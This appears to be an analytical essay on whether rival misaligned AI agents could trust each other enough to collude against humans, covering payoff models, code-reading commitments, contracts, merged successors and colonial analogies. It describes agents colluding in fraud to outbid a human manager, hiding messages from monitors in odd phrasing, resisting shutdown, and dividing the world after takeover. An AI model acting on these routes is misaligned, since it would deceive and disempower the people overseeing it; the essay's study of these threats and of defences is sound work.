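A pact to wait could improve two agents' prospects, but according to the argument, it would collapse. The scores below illustrate this, and a higher score means better prospects.

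| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50 each | A 10, B 51 |
| A strikes | A 51, B 10 | 20 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, but the result depends on a single point of payoff. If a surprise attack were worth 49 instead of 51, neither agent would gain by breaking a pact that the other was keeping. An agent would then do better to wait if it were at least 91% sure that the other would wait too. That is a lot of confidence to have in a partner planning its own conquest, but agents able to monitor each other closely might reach it.

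A larger problem is that the formula treats the status quo as worth nothing to the agent. It sets S, from the earlier condition for joining a bloc, to zero, so any chance of success is worth taking. An agent that values its present position a fifth as much as the whole world would be foolish to attack with a 1% chance of success. The argument therefore fits an agent that expects its developer to delete or retrain it next week much better than one that can pursue its goal modestly for years.

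Critics have also questioned whether only one goal can win. An agent that wants red paperclips and one that wants blue could divide the world 70 to 30, or agree on purple ones. Others answered that human superpowers have not been able to sign a contract that guarantees peace, and that parties often lack information about each other or can't commit to a deal. A peaceful division would remove the final war but not the pressure to hurry. If 15 agents divide the world equally, each gets a fifteenth. To an agent that maximises its expected payoff, that is worth as much as a one-in-fifteen chance of everything. It could therefore want to act before newcomers arrived to claim a share, unless each newcomer made the attack on humans more likely to succeed.

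Fear of stronger systems can also make agents cautious. In one tabletop exercise where all the AIs were misaligned, they refused to improve themselves rapidly because they doubted they could control the resulting superintelligences.

Rivals hardly matter if one agent becomes overwhelmingly powerful within months, as the argument's author concedes. If progress is slower, the argument implies that agents would often act against whichever of them was closest to winning, and would help humans to stop it, as B and C do when humans have a power of 1.5. Humans would then have a reason to improve their defences after each attempt they survived. But if 50 agents each made an attempt with a 1% chance of success, and humans learned nothing from the early failures, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one succeeded.

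## How agents could make binding agreements

Agent A, with a power of 5, and agent B, with 4, could not exclude humans with a power of 3, because B expected A to turn on it afterwards. If nobody is excluded, B keeps a third of the prize. If B helps A exclude the humans, B gets four ninths if A spares it and nothing if A betrays it. B should therefore help only if it is more than 75% sure that A will keep its word.

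People who expect AI agents to unite have suggested four ways for A to earn that much confidence. The agents could read each other's code, build a successor that serves them both, reason so similarly that each can predict the other, or talk to each other far more than either talks to humans. If A could also bind itself to humans, all three could agree on a division and avoid a fight, but if agents can make binding promises only to one another, they are more likely to exclude humans.

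### Reading each other's code

Suppose Norden and Calder bid for oak through programs, and each program can read the other before it bids. As in the earlier auction, each company makes 3 if both bid low and 1 if both bid high. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that bids low if the other program is identical to it and high otherwise. If both companies submit this program, neither gains by switching to a different one, because the other company would then bid high and the company that switched would make at most 1. But the programs would stop cooperating if they differed by even one character.

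Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study a sturdier program, which Critch and colleagues introduced in 2022. Adapted to the auction, it works like this:

```
Read the other agent's program.
Search for a proof, at most k symbols long,
    that it will bid low against this program.
If the search finds a proof, bid low.
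Otherwise, bid high.
```

No opponent can exploit this program, because it bids low only after proving that the other program will too. Two copies of it can both bid low, even though each must first prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, explains why. It states that if a formal system can prove "if a proof of X exists, then X is true", it can also prove X. Here X is the statement that both copies bid low. If a short enough proof of X exists, both copies find it and bid low, which makes X true. The system can prove this, so it can also prove X, and the copies bid low as long as k is large enough.

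Agents that can read each other's programs may still fail to cooperate. If both companies submit programs that always bid high, neither gains by switching alone. Duclaux and colleagues also matched the proof-seeking program against a more trusting one, which bids low unless it finds a proof that its opponent will bid high. The proof-seeking program bids high and the trusting one bids low, so the trusting program's company earns nothing. In simulations where more successful programs spread, every population became fully cooperative when there were eight programs, but 2.5% of populations did not when there were ten.

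Unlike a short program, a language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably work out from them what it will do in a new situation. Rival developers also usually keep those numbers secret. Even if A showed B its program, B would need to know that A is actually running it. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each agent can change what it does without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes are those that were stable when neither could read the other's program, which in the auction means two high bids. Testing a copy of A in a simulated takeover has a similar weakness, because the test deters betrayal only if A can't tell it from a real takeover.

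If Anyone Builds It suggests that AIs could redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, and that the gains would be worth a lot of effort. This may be possible for systems far more capable than today's, but nobody has shown how to do it with a neural network.

Today's agents could instead hand particular decisions to a short program and let their partners read the program. Searching for formal proofs is impractical for most programs, so *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of one another's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measured how well models can predict what a program will do. The researchers gave models 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always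 cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play one another, and let them rewrite their programs after seeing their opponent's. Some agents had instructions to deceive, and their programs sometimes contained feints, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. After the first round, the programs relied less on reading the opponent's code and more on the opponent's earlier moves.

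An accuracy of 84% might be enough for B. Suppose B thinks there is an even chance that A is honest, and it judges A correctly 84% of the time whether or not A is honest. If B judges A to be honest, its confidence rises to 84%, above the 75% it needs. If B had started at 30%, the same judgment would raise its confidence to only 69%, and it would stay out. But A is much harder to judge than a short strategy, and it can also do things that no shared program controls.

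Humans can read short programs too, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner count as an advantage of the approach. Humans can also make some commitments that others can inspect, and Duclaux and colleagues list company bylaws and government constitutions alongside software. Norden, for example, could adopt a bylaw protecting any agent that reports a fraud. But humans can't check the mind of an agent that wants to mislead them. If agents learned to check each other's minds, they could build trust in a way that left humans out.

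### Contracts that an outsider enforces

Agents can also sign contracts and leave the enforcement to someone else. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba play four games in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each player is tempted not to. They told each model to maximise its own points, then changed the rules in several ways and measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation the players obtained.

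| Rule | How it works | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | The players meet once | 7% |
| Reputation | Partners change every round, and players see records of past play | 23% to 32% |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and remember the last three rounds | 59% |
| Mediator | Players may let a mediator choose for them, by a rule they know in advance | 70% |
| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 80% |

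The models wrote the contracts and the mediators' rules, then voted on which to use. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Repetition, mediators and contracts all led to nearly the full gain from cooperation in a simulation where users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. Without any of these, the small amount of cooperation mostly disappeared.

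*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts written as code with contracts in plain language. Two copies of a model had to cross a board of red, blue and neutral tiles, paying a chip of the matching colour for each red or blue tile and a green chip for each neutral one. Each copy had two green chips, and the rest of its chips were all red for one copy and all blue for the other. They could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep the promise.

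With contracts in code, software made the payments automatically, and a player that couldn't pay lost all its points. With contracts in plain language, another model decided whether the agreement covered each move. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a contract in code and 46% with one in plain language. The agents with plain-language contracts traded less and seemed to assume that the contract was enough.

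On boards where only one player needed help, contracts written in code raised the weaker player's reward by 68% but didn't significantly change the stronger player's. If the same held for A and B, B would want a contract much more than A would.

In both experiments, the researchers' software carried out the agreements. A company like Norden can sue Calder for breaking a contract, but B could not ask a court to make A hand over B's share of a stolen power station. Agents planning to exclude humans would need an enforcer that humans don't control, such as payment software that nobody can switch off. That software could transfer money, but it would be much less useful for enforcing a promise not to attack.

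As long as human courts enforce contracts, a contract can bind agents to humans at least as firmly as to each other. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that rival models would cooperate under human law than that they could form a bloc outside it. However, Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same arrangements could support collusion at other people's expense.

### Building one successor

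In *trade or merge?* (2008), the computer engineer Wei Dai compared cooperating AIs to two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and work with incomplete information about each other. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but their managers may pursue their own interests. Dai thought merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies, since two AIs could create a third to pursue their combined aims.

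If the two agents' goals are U₁ and U₂, the successor would maximise

w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂

where the weight w is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose one agent wants theorems, the other wants paperclips, and together they hold 60 units of computing power and 60 of steel. A unit of computing power yields 3 theorems or 1 paperclip, and a unit of steel yields 1 theorem or 3 paperclips. If the agents split both resources equally and work alone, they get 120 theorems and 120 paperclips. The table shows what a successor would make instead.

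| Weight on theorems | Theorems | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Below ¼ | 0 | 240 |
| Between ¼ and ¾ | 180 | 180 |
| Above ¾ | 240 | 0 |

With any weight in the middle range, both agents do 50% better than they would alone. They could get the same result by trading steel for computing power, but each would still have to worry about what the other might do with its half. A merger removes that risk because only one agent remains. If each additional theorem or paperclip mattered less than the one before, the division would change gradually with the weight instead of jumping.

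In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai was replying to Robin Hanson, who had written that such laws could also protect humans living among much more capable robots, as a foreign country's laws protect the retirees who live there.

Dai also concluded that an AI whose users can shut it down or change it could not merge with an AI that lacks this feature. He counted this as a competitive disadvantage for safe designs. This limit would also keep obedient agents out of a merger against humans, though it wouldn't stop disobedient ones from merging.

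The agents would have to trust each other while they build the successor. If the theorem agent secretly gave its own goal a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5, it would get 240 theorems and the other agent would get nothing. An agent that could make 120 paperclips alone should agree to merge only if it is more than two thirds sure that the successor will be as promised. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis concedes that agents might sabotage the work, but answers that humans sometimes manage joint projects such as treaties, and that agents might find a cryptographic way to approve the successor only if it has the promised goals.

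Another suggestion, from an online discussion, is to build the successor at a site both agents can watch and hand over resources gradually, so that an agent that noticed cheating could stop before it had lost much. But a successor with the wrong weight could act fairly until it held everything. Human developers face the same difficulty with a model that behaves well only until it has power. Ruthenis assumes that superintelligent agents would have solved this problem for themselves.

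His version also has a timing problem. He expects that the agents could not build the successor while humans were still in charge, so they would have to exclude humans first. A could then expel B before the successor was built. The planned merger would reassure B only if A had some other reason not to do this. The scenario AI 2027 avoids the problem because the American and Chinese governments agree to replace their AIs with a joint successor.

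Humans would struggle to take part in such a merger on equal terms. Ruthenis argues that people who could not align their AIs also could not write down their own values precisely or check whether a proposed successor had them. One of the AIs could help, but it would gain little by including humans, and it could pass off a false solution as a real one. To check the design, humans would need an AI they already had good reason to trust.

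### Reasoning alike

Ruthenis also summarises an argument that agents could conspire without exchanging messages, which would leave human monitors with none to find. An agent decides by predicting which action will best serve its goals, and that question has only one true answer. Agents that keep improving their reasoning should therefore develop increasingly similar methods, whatever their goals, and each could predict the others by examining itself. An agent that decided to conspire and share the gains honestly could expect the others to do the same. If it planned to cheat, it could expect them to cheat too, which would leave everyone worse off. The agents would therefore all cooperate honestly.

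This extends the twin prisoner's dilemma from copies to strangers. Whether it works depends on how far better reasoning leads agents to the same choice. Better reasoning can establish what will happen after each possible action, but not whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what others will choose. Causal and evidential decision theorists dispute that question even when they agree on every fact, so two excellent predictors could act differently. Agents with limited computing time also have to take shortcuts, and they may have learned different ones.

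Today's models do reason alike in simple games, but that reasoning usually leads them to defect. When Tewolde and colleagues let the models play once with no contract or other aid, the newer models from all four companies defected almost every time. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned trust or the common good. Only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in most games. The models were told to maximise their own points and may have been repeating textbook advice, so more capable agents could reason differently. Still, the result shows that similar reasoning can also keep agents from cooperating.

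Even if B could predict A accurately, it would help only if it predicted that A would keep its word once doing so no longer benefited A. After the humans were gone, A could expel B but B could not expel A, so B would have no similar choice for A's to mirror. An agent that follows functional decision theory might still keep its word, because it picks the policy that works best given that B can foresee it. An agent that considers only what its next act will cause would betray B, and B would foresee this and refuse to help.

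In Ruthenis's comparison with two criminals who give matching alibis, humans are like a third suspect whom the other two barely know. They don't set out to blame him, but his story doesn't match theirs. A very capable agent might predict humans well, but humans could not predict the agent, so they would have no reason to expect it to return a favour. Of the four methods, this one would be the hardest for humans to join.

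### Talking more than humans can follow

Ruthenis finds these exotic methods plausible but thinks agents may not need them. He mainly argues that agents will be able to talk to each other faster and more fully than to humans. He points to rival colonial powers, and to oligarchs who hate one another but still exploit the same population. Parties that meet often have more chances to defend their interests, so their agreements tend to favour them over anyone who is seldom present.

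Suppose Norden's and Calder's agents run a fraud that brings them 10 units each. Norden's manager grows suspicious and offers Norden's agent 12 units to expose it. The manager speaks to the agent once a week, while the two agents exchange hundreds of messages a day. Norden's agent mentions the offer to Calder's agent, which responds by giving it 13 units and keeping 7. By the next meeting, Calder's agent has outbid the manager without the manager knowing. Ruthenis describes a similar sequence, in which one side uses an outsider's offer to win concessions from its rival until the rival makes a better offer.

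The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged 70,000 messages and files in about five days. A person who read one item a minute for eight hours a day would need 146 days to get through them.

But talking quickly doesn't make a promise binding. In the board game, Wyse and colleagues found that players without contracts failed to make 32% of the payments they had promised on average, partly because some had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. If Calder's agent broke its promises 32% of the time, its offer of 13 units would be worth only 8.8, and Norden's agent would do better to take a reliable 12 from the manager. As Barnett argued, though, an agent without legal rights has little reason to rely on a company's promise either.

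Speed also matters less when humans can offer more than the agents would gain by colluding. The whole fraud brings in 20 units, so Calder's agent could never outbid a standing reward of 21, however quickly it negotiated. The reward would cost Norden more than the 10 units it loses to the fraud, unless Calder agreed to share the expense. If the agents were dividing something much larger, such as control of an economy, humans would have nothing comparable to offer.

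Humans have the best chance of countering this method, because they control many of the channels. They can make agents wait for approval, limit what agents send each other, or use AI advisers that can negotiate as fast as the agents do. Ruthenis warns that agents might hide messages in slightly odd phrasing or programming habits that only another superintelligence would notice. An AI assigned to look for such messages might decode one that argues it should change sides.

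### Agents that forget

In a comment under Ruthenis's post, a reader objected that the agents it describes don't resemble working software. Large services often handle each request separately and then erase all memory of it. An AI built this way might plan five minutes of care for a hospital patient and, milliseconds later, check whether a building is stable. It wouldn't know the date, who had sent the request or whether anyone was watching. Its developers would have trimmed it to run quickly, leaving no time for it to imagine deals with other AIs. The commenter claimed only that this made collusion much harder, not that it was a complete defence.

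The design would interfere most with bargaining through repeated talk, which relies on memory of past dealings. It would also make it hard for agents to build a successor together, which takes a long time. It offers less protection against contracts, because the enforcer can keep the record. Agents that reason alike can cooperate without any memory of each other, though they need time to think.

Many agents now in use, however, work for hours, keep notes, and can leave information where other agents will find it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Norden could still start its purchasing agent afresh for every shipment, but the agent would then forget which suppliers had delivered rotten oak. Norden would have to keep those records somewhere the agent could read them but no agent could leave a message.

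## Agents that side with humans

Even agents that could trust one another completely would not exclude humans if enough of them cared what happened to humans. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis assumed that none of them would. In *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies*, the LessWrong user jacob_cannell objected that Ruthenis was attacking a straw man. He thought a better reason for hope is that some agents will be partially aligned, giving human interests some weight among their other goals. These agents would naturally join with humans, and the fully misaligned agents might form an opposing group.

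Ruthenis answered that plenty of people do hold the position he had attacked, but he accepted that it wasn't the strongest one.

### Concern for humans as common ground

jacob_cannell described humanity as the partially aligned agents' "centroid schelling point". A Schelling point is an option that people settle on without discussion because it stands out, and a centroid is the middle of a set of points. Partially aligned agents may want very different things, but all of them care somewhat about humans.

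Suppose that each of n agents gives a weight of a to human interests and 1 − a to a project that no other agent cares about. A unit of resources spent on humans is worth a to every agent. If the agents instead divide the unit equally among their own projects, each gets only (1 − a)/n. They all prefer to spend it on humans when

n > (1 − a)/a

Three agents are enough if the weight is 30%, but it takes at least ten if the weight is 10%. A single agent with either weight would spend all its resources on its own project, at least if each extra unit is worth as much to it as the last. Humans could therefore do better under many slightly aligned agents that share power than under one of them alone.

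The agents must also agree on what human interests are, and they could do so without any of them wanting humans in charge. They might feed and protect people while making every decision themselves. This would still exclude people, who would have lost their say.

Misaligned agents could also outbid the humans. In the 40-unit example, two agents could win over a third by offering it more than an equal share.

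jacob_cannell cited the Second World War as a precedent. He argued that democracy united the Allies because it aligned their governments more closely with their citizens, whereas the Axis powers joined forces out of necessity and would have fought each other if they had won. But fear of Germany did more than shared values to hold the Allies together. The Soviet Union, a dictatorship, did much of their fighting, and jacob_cannell himself noted that it came into conflict with the West as soon as the war ended.

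The war also began with a pact between enemies, which shows that a bloc can ruin a third party without lasting long. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union secretly agreed to divide Poland and other neighbouring countries between them. Poland lost its independence within weeks, and Germany broke the pact in 1941 by invading the Soviet Union.

For mixed camps to protect humans, four things must be true:

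- Enough agents care about humans to take their side.
- Those agents and the humans are strong enough together to defeat the others, or to make exclusion too costly.
- They find out about a plan while they can still stop it.
- Humans and helpful agents can tell friends from enemies.

### Whether enough agents would care

jacob_cannell argued that AIs trained on human language will be far more human than alien. But he didn't think this meant they would be kind, since an AI could be perfectly human and still be more dangerous than Hitler.

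The number of independently formed sets of values may matter more than the number of agents. In an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in September 2025, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. About ten minds would then decide almost everything. If each has a 10% chance of caring enough about humans to help them, the chance that at least one does is 65% when they develop their values independently, but 10% when similar training makes them all turn out the same way.

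In the second case, mixed camps never form, because either all ten care about humans or none do. The argument for mixed camps therefore depends on rival developers' models being different, as premise 1 does, and the evidence that those models share many preferences weakens both the argument and the premise.

### Telling friends from enemies

In another comment, jacob_cannell gave a reason to doubt that humans could recognise their allies. He expected instrumental convergence to make aligned and misaligned agents begin with much the same steps. Both would say and appear to do all the right things.

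If Norden's loyal and disloyal agents are equally likely to volunteer to hunt for fraud, Norden can't use an offer of help to judge whether an agent is loyal. A tip about a hidden bank account is more useful, because Norden can check the account without knowing why the agent reported it. But a disloyal agent could expose a rival's small fraud to make Norden less likely to suspect its own larger one.

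Agents may also struggle to tell which other agents share their goals. On its blog, Redwood Research expected that many misaligned AIs would either have clearly selfish goals or be quite unsure what they would value after careful reflection. These AIs would be less sure that other AIs would end up sharing their goals, which might make a deal with humans more attractive. A reader objected that an AI could be unsure of its own values and still believe that misaligned AIs would all reach similar ones after reflection, as some people believe humans would.

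### Rival colonisers and their local allies

Ruthenis supported his case with an imagined story in which two industrial nations, hostile to each other, both want to colonise a tribe's land. A clever member of the tribe offers to lead one nation into a trap in return for protection. But the two nations talk to each other far more often than to the tribe, and they end up cheating it together.

jacob_cannell described real colonisation as "many competing colonizers fighting in a race to colonize the world", with very little cooperation among them and with local peoples picking sides. Ruthenis asked how often those peoples ended up better off for picking a side. The answer was that they generally didn't, but that outcomes varied greatly. The Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and jacob_cannell thought their choice of allies had probably mattered.

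Both descriptions fit parts of the historical record. Britain and France fought repeatedly over North America in the eighteenth century, with Native nations on each side. Ruthenis's account fits Africa better. Fourteen states, most of them European, met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 without any African rulers and agreed on rules for claiming African territory. By 1914 European powers held almost the whole continent, and they had not gone to war with each other over it.

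In 1900, Russia and Japan joined six other powers in sending troops to put down the Boxer uprising in China. By 1904, they were at war with each other.

The table gives four cases in which local peoples chose a side.

| People | Whom they sided with | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tlaxcala, in Mexico | Spain, against the Mexica (Aztecs), from 1519 | They kept their own local government and won privileges under Spanish rule |
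| Mohegan, in New England | English colonists, against the Pequot in 1637 and other Native nations in 1675–76 | They survived as a people but lost most of their land |
| Narragansett, in New England | English colonists, against the Pequot in 1637 | English colonists attacked them in 1675 and killed hundreds |
| Cherokee, in the American South | Britain, in the American Revolution; then the United States, against the Red Stick Creeks in 1814 | The United States expelled most of them from their land in 1838 |

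The Pequot lost to an alliance that included their own neighbours, so jacob_cannell was right that alliances mattered. But choosing the winning side, as the Narragansett did in 1637, wasn't enough. The Cherokee helped General Andrew Jackson in 1814, and in 1830, as president, he signed the Indian Removal Act. When Britain made peace with the United States in 1783, it handed over land where its Native allies lived, and the treaty didn't mention them. Allies were useful while the colonisers still had an enemy to fight. An agent might likewise protect humans only until it had defeated its rivals.

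Picking the right ally is also hard. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, an online comment, considers what the Mexica ruler Moctezuma II could have done about the Spanish commander Hernán Cortés. Killing Cortés might only have bought time and brought worse retribution. Resisting for longer might have preserved some dignity at a catastrophic cost. The Tlaxcala may have saved lives by allying with the Spaniards early. The comment concludes that, even with centuries of hindsight, it is "super hard" to say which response would have been best.

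### Horses and Atlantis

In his exchange with Robin Hanson about whether AIs would form a coalition, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that AIs would gang up on humans much as humans ganged up on horses and farm animals. Hanson replied that horses coordinate terribly compared with humans, that horses didn't build humans, and that humans didn't start out in a horse society, each serving a particular horse.

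Kokotajlo agreed that poor coordination was a large part of why horses lost. He wrote that horses could once have crushed humans, and could even have gone on strike in the 1900s, but weren't smart enough. He thought AIs would similarly outmatch humans. He granted that humans have a huge advantage in building the AIs, but only if they use it to align the AIs or limit what they can do.

Kokotajlo didn't think the service relationship mattered much, and illustrated this with an imaginary Atlantis that European explorers reach in 1500. Cliffs make it impossible to invade, so the Europeans trade instead. Atlantean law forbids the locals to learn European languages or to understand how European technology works. He included this rule because humans would be unable to keep up with AIs however hard they tried. The Atlanteans buy European slaves and hire European servants, craftsmen and managers.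 By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo thought it very implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in control, even though the change was gradual and the Europeans had begun as their servants.

The story supports Kokotajlo's claim that starting out as servants doesn't guarantee obedience. But his Europeans arrive with a shared language and loyalties to one another, whereas developers try to train each agent to serve its principal. The dispute is over how well that training works. If it mostly fails, agents could resemble the Europeans in Atlantis, but if it partly succeeds, some would defend the people they serve, as Hanson's argument suggests.

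Kokotajlo thought most of the AIs might join humans to defeat one AI, but asked who would be next. He argued that because AIs would be gaining power quickly, humans would eventually become a burden to their own side, and that a side that didn't care about human casualties would have an advantage in battle. He expected each group of AIs to recruit human followers at first, mostly through very persuasive false promises, and to discard them once the AIs had settled their conflict. He also thought it plausible that there would be no rival groups, because the AIs might be copies of one model or have similar training.

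This reasoning relies on the AIs not caring about humans. An agent that protects people for their own sake wouldn't abandon them when they stopped being useful. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore strong against alliances of convenience but weak against alliances with partially aligned agents. Such agents would still be at a disadvantage in a war if they tried to spare civilians.

He conceded that developers might be able to build AIs that fail to coordinate even when it would benefit them, for example by training them to be bad at it or rewarding them heavily for betraying one another, but he doubted that this would happen by default. Developers have more time to try if AIs' ability to coordinate improves slowly. Humans might also hand over control while AIs were only modestly better than people at acting together, so humans would not have to withstand perfect coordination before then.

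### What one dissenting agent can do

A single agent that sides with humans can sometimes stop a plot by reporting it. Suppose each agent that a bloc tries to recruit has an independent 5% chance of alerting humans. The chance that nobody reports the plot is about 60% if the bloc approaches 10 agents, but only about 0.6% if it approaches 100, so a plot that needs many members would almost certainly be reported.

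Recruiters would be selective, though. If they approached only agents that had already cheated in small ways, each might have a 0.5% chance of telling a human, and a plot with 100 recruits would stay secret about 61% of the time. If the recruits were copies that always made the same choice, asking a hundred of them would be no riskier than asking one. That may partly explain why none of the roughly 1,200 agents in the July 2026 incident alerted a human.

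Humans also have to believe the warning and have time to act on it. Suppose each of Norden's 1,000 agents has a 1% chance per year of raising a false alarm, and one real plot is reported in a decade. Only about one warning in a hundred would be genuine. The conspirators could also accuse the honest agent first. Evidence that Norden can check quickly is therefore worth much more than an accusation alone. Even a convincing warning comes too late if the bloc already controls the communications or power supplies that humans need to respond.

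A dissenter can also stop a plan by refusing to do its part, as long as nobody else can do that part. Suppose Norden sends large payments only after three agents from different developers approve them, and each agent has a 20% chance of going along with a fraud. If they decide independently, all three approve a fraud 0.8% of the time. If all three instead ran on the same model and always agreed, they would approve it 20% of the time.

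If each of five agents could instead make the payment alone, there would be a 67% chance that at least one was willing to commit the fraud, and the honest ones couldn't stop it by refusing. Adding agents therefore makes Norden safer when every agent has to approve a payment, but less safe when any one of them can make it.

Conspirators trying to seize control of a country would probably have more than one way to do it. If one agent refused to shut down a power station, that station could keep running, but the bloc might be able to target another. The dissenter would then have to resist actively, like the third agent in the example of the 40 units.

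### Property and contract rights for agents

Like Barnett, Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose legal rights to give even agents that don't care about humans a reason to deal with them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Virginia Law Review, 2026), they argue that AGIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights, although they too are not human and may pursue aims that people dislike.

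Under current law, an AGI would be the property of its developer. A company would have a strong reason to shut down or reprogram an AGI whose goals only partly matched its own, since a system that shared 80% of its goals would be much more valuable than one that shared 40%. The AGI would have a strong reason to resist, and its resistance would give companies and governments more reason to act against it. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side tries to disable or destroy the other.

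Humans could try two remedies simpler than trade. They could threaten to punish AGIs that misbehave, but an agent that already expects its developer to shut it down has little more to lose. They could instead grant AGIs a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, but they could not credibly promise to keep honouring it as AGIs grew more capable. Unlike trade, which can benefit both sides, this right would make AGIs better off only by making humans worse off.

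Salib and Goldstein's case for peace between AGIs and humans rests on billions of ordinary exchanges, such as computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Each exchange is small enough for a court to enforce, and war would end all of them. They don't expect the two sides to sign a contract promising not to destroy each other, because if either side broke it, the other would no longer exist to sue.

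Suppose the payoffs are those of the oak auction, with peace in place of a low bid and an attack in place of a high one. Trade also adds 1 unit a year to each side while peace lasts, and each side values a year's gain at 90% of the previous year's. Those gains are worth 10 in total, so mutual peace is worth 13 instead of 3. A side should now keep the peace if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. War remains possible, since a side that is sure the other will attack still does better by attacking, but avoiding it takes much less trust.

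Giving agents property rights could lead more of them to side with humans. An agent that relies on human courts to protect its savings has a selfish reason to report a plot to overthrow them. Property rights would also make a reward for informing more credible, which addresses Barnett's objection that an agent without rights can't count on being rewarded.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply on If Anyone Builds It that AIs could follow such rules among themselves and exclude humans. They note that humans never respected the property rights of dodos, and until fairly recently often didn't respect those of people from other cultures. They doubt that humans would have enough to offer for AIs to include them in trade or treaties.

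Salib and Goldstein partly answer this by arguing that humans would have something to sell for longer than many people expect. Suppose an agent can design 100 circuits or inspect 10 loads of oak in an hour, while a person can design one circuit or inspect one load. Inspecting a load takes the agent as long as designing 10 circuits, but takes the person only as long as designing one. The agent therefore gains by trading the person fewer than 10 circuits for an inspection, even though it is faster at both jobs.

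Comparative advantage gives the agent a reason to trade with the person, but not always a reason to leave the person's property alone. Trading lets the agent design at most nine more circuits an hour. If it could take the person's land and electricity and use them to run a second agent that designs 100 circuits an hour, trading would leave it worse off. Comparative advantage therefore protects people only while the agent gains more from trading with them than it would from taking their resources.

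Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would not solve every problem and that AGIs should also have legal duties. A larger problem is who would enforce the law. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, and six years later the federal government expelled the Cherokee anyway. While humans run the courts and the police, agents have to worry about whether humans will honour agents' rights, and if agents took over that work, humans would depend on them in the same way.

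## Losing control through competition alone

Premise 3, that humans keep their resources and control as long as agents don't form a bloc, could be false. Even if the sceptics are right that rival agents never unite, companies and governments could hand over one decision after another to agents because their competitors do. Agents could come to run the courts and the police this way without any of them having planned it. Agents that keep resources for themselves could also spread faster than agents that don't. And agents competing for land, electricity or computer networks could harm people who have no part in the contest.

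### A catastrophe without a plot

In March 2021 Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI risk, told a story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that several powerful actors exist instead of one. The story, which he called the Production Web, has these steps:

1. Rival software companies use a new algorithm to build management assistants, which read a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work.
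2. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind, so almost every industry adopts the software.
3. The most automated companies negotiate fastest and trade more and more with one another. Suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and robotic factories form a web that needs nothing from companies outside it.
4. One company adapts the software to do engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, most companies in the web replace all their workers with software and robots, and compensate them generously.
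5. Banks run by people are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose track of what they do. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show the harm to consumers that competition law requires.
6. People eventually realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then they depend on the companies' facilities and can't break through their defences. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, because the machines don't need them.

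No company in the story sets out to get rid of humans or agrees with another company to do so. Critch then changed the details, but every version ends with human extinction. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries attract the companies with looser rules, and stricter countries relax theirs or lose influence. When people want to shut the companies down, governments can do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

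Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues no matter which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. If Norden's board refused to automate, Calder would supply Norden's customers and the process would continue without Norden. Making one company's agents safer could fail to stop the process for the same reason.

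In the fastest version, automated organisations trade in a new digital currency, and three of them build factories that build more factories. To avoid a conflict, these three divide the Earth and the space above it among themselves. The agreement leaves humans out, although the three didn't need a plan against humans to reach it. So even if competition starts without a bloc, it could produce one later, when only a few winners remain.

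### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made a more general argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without that need.

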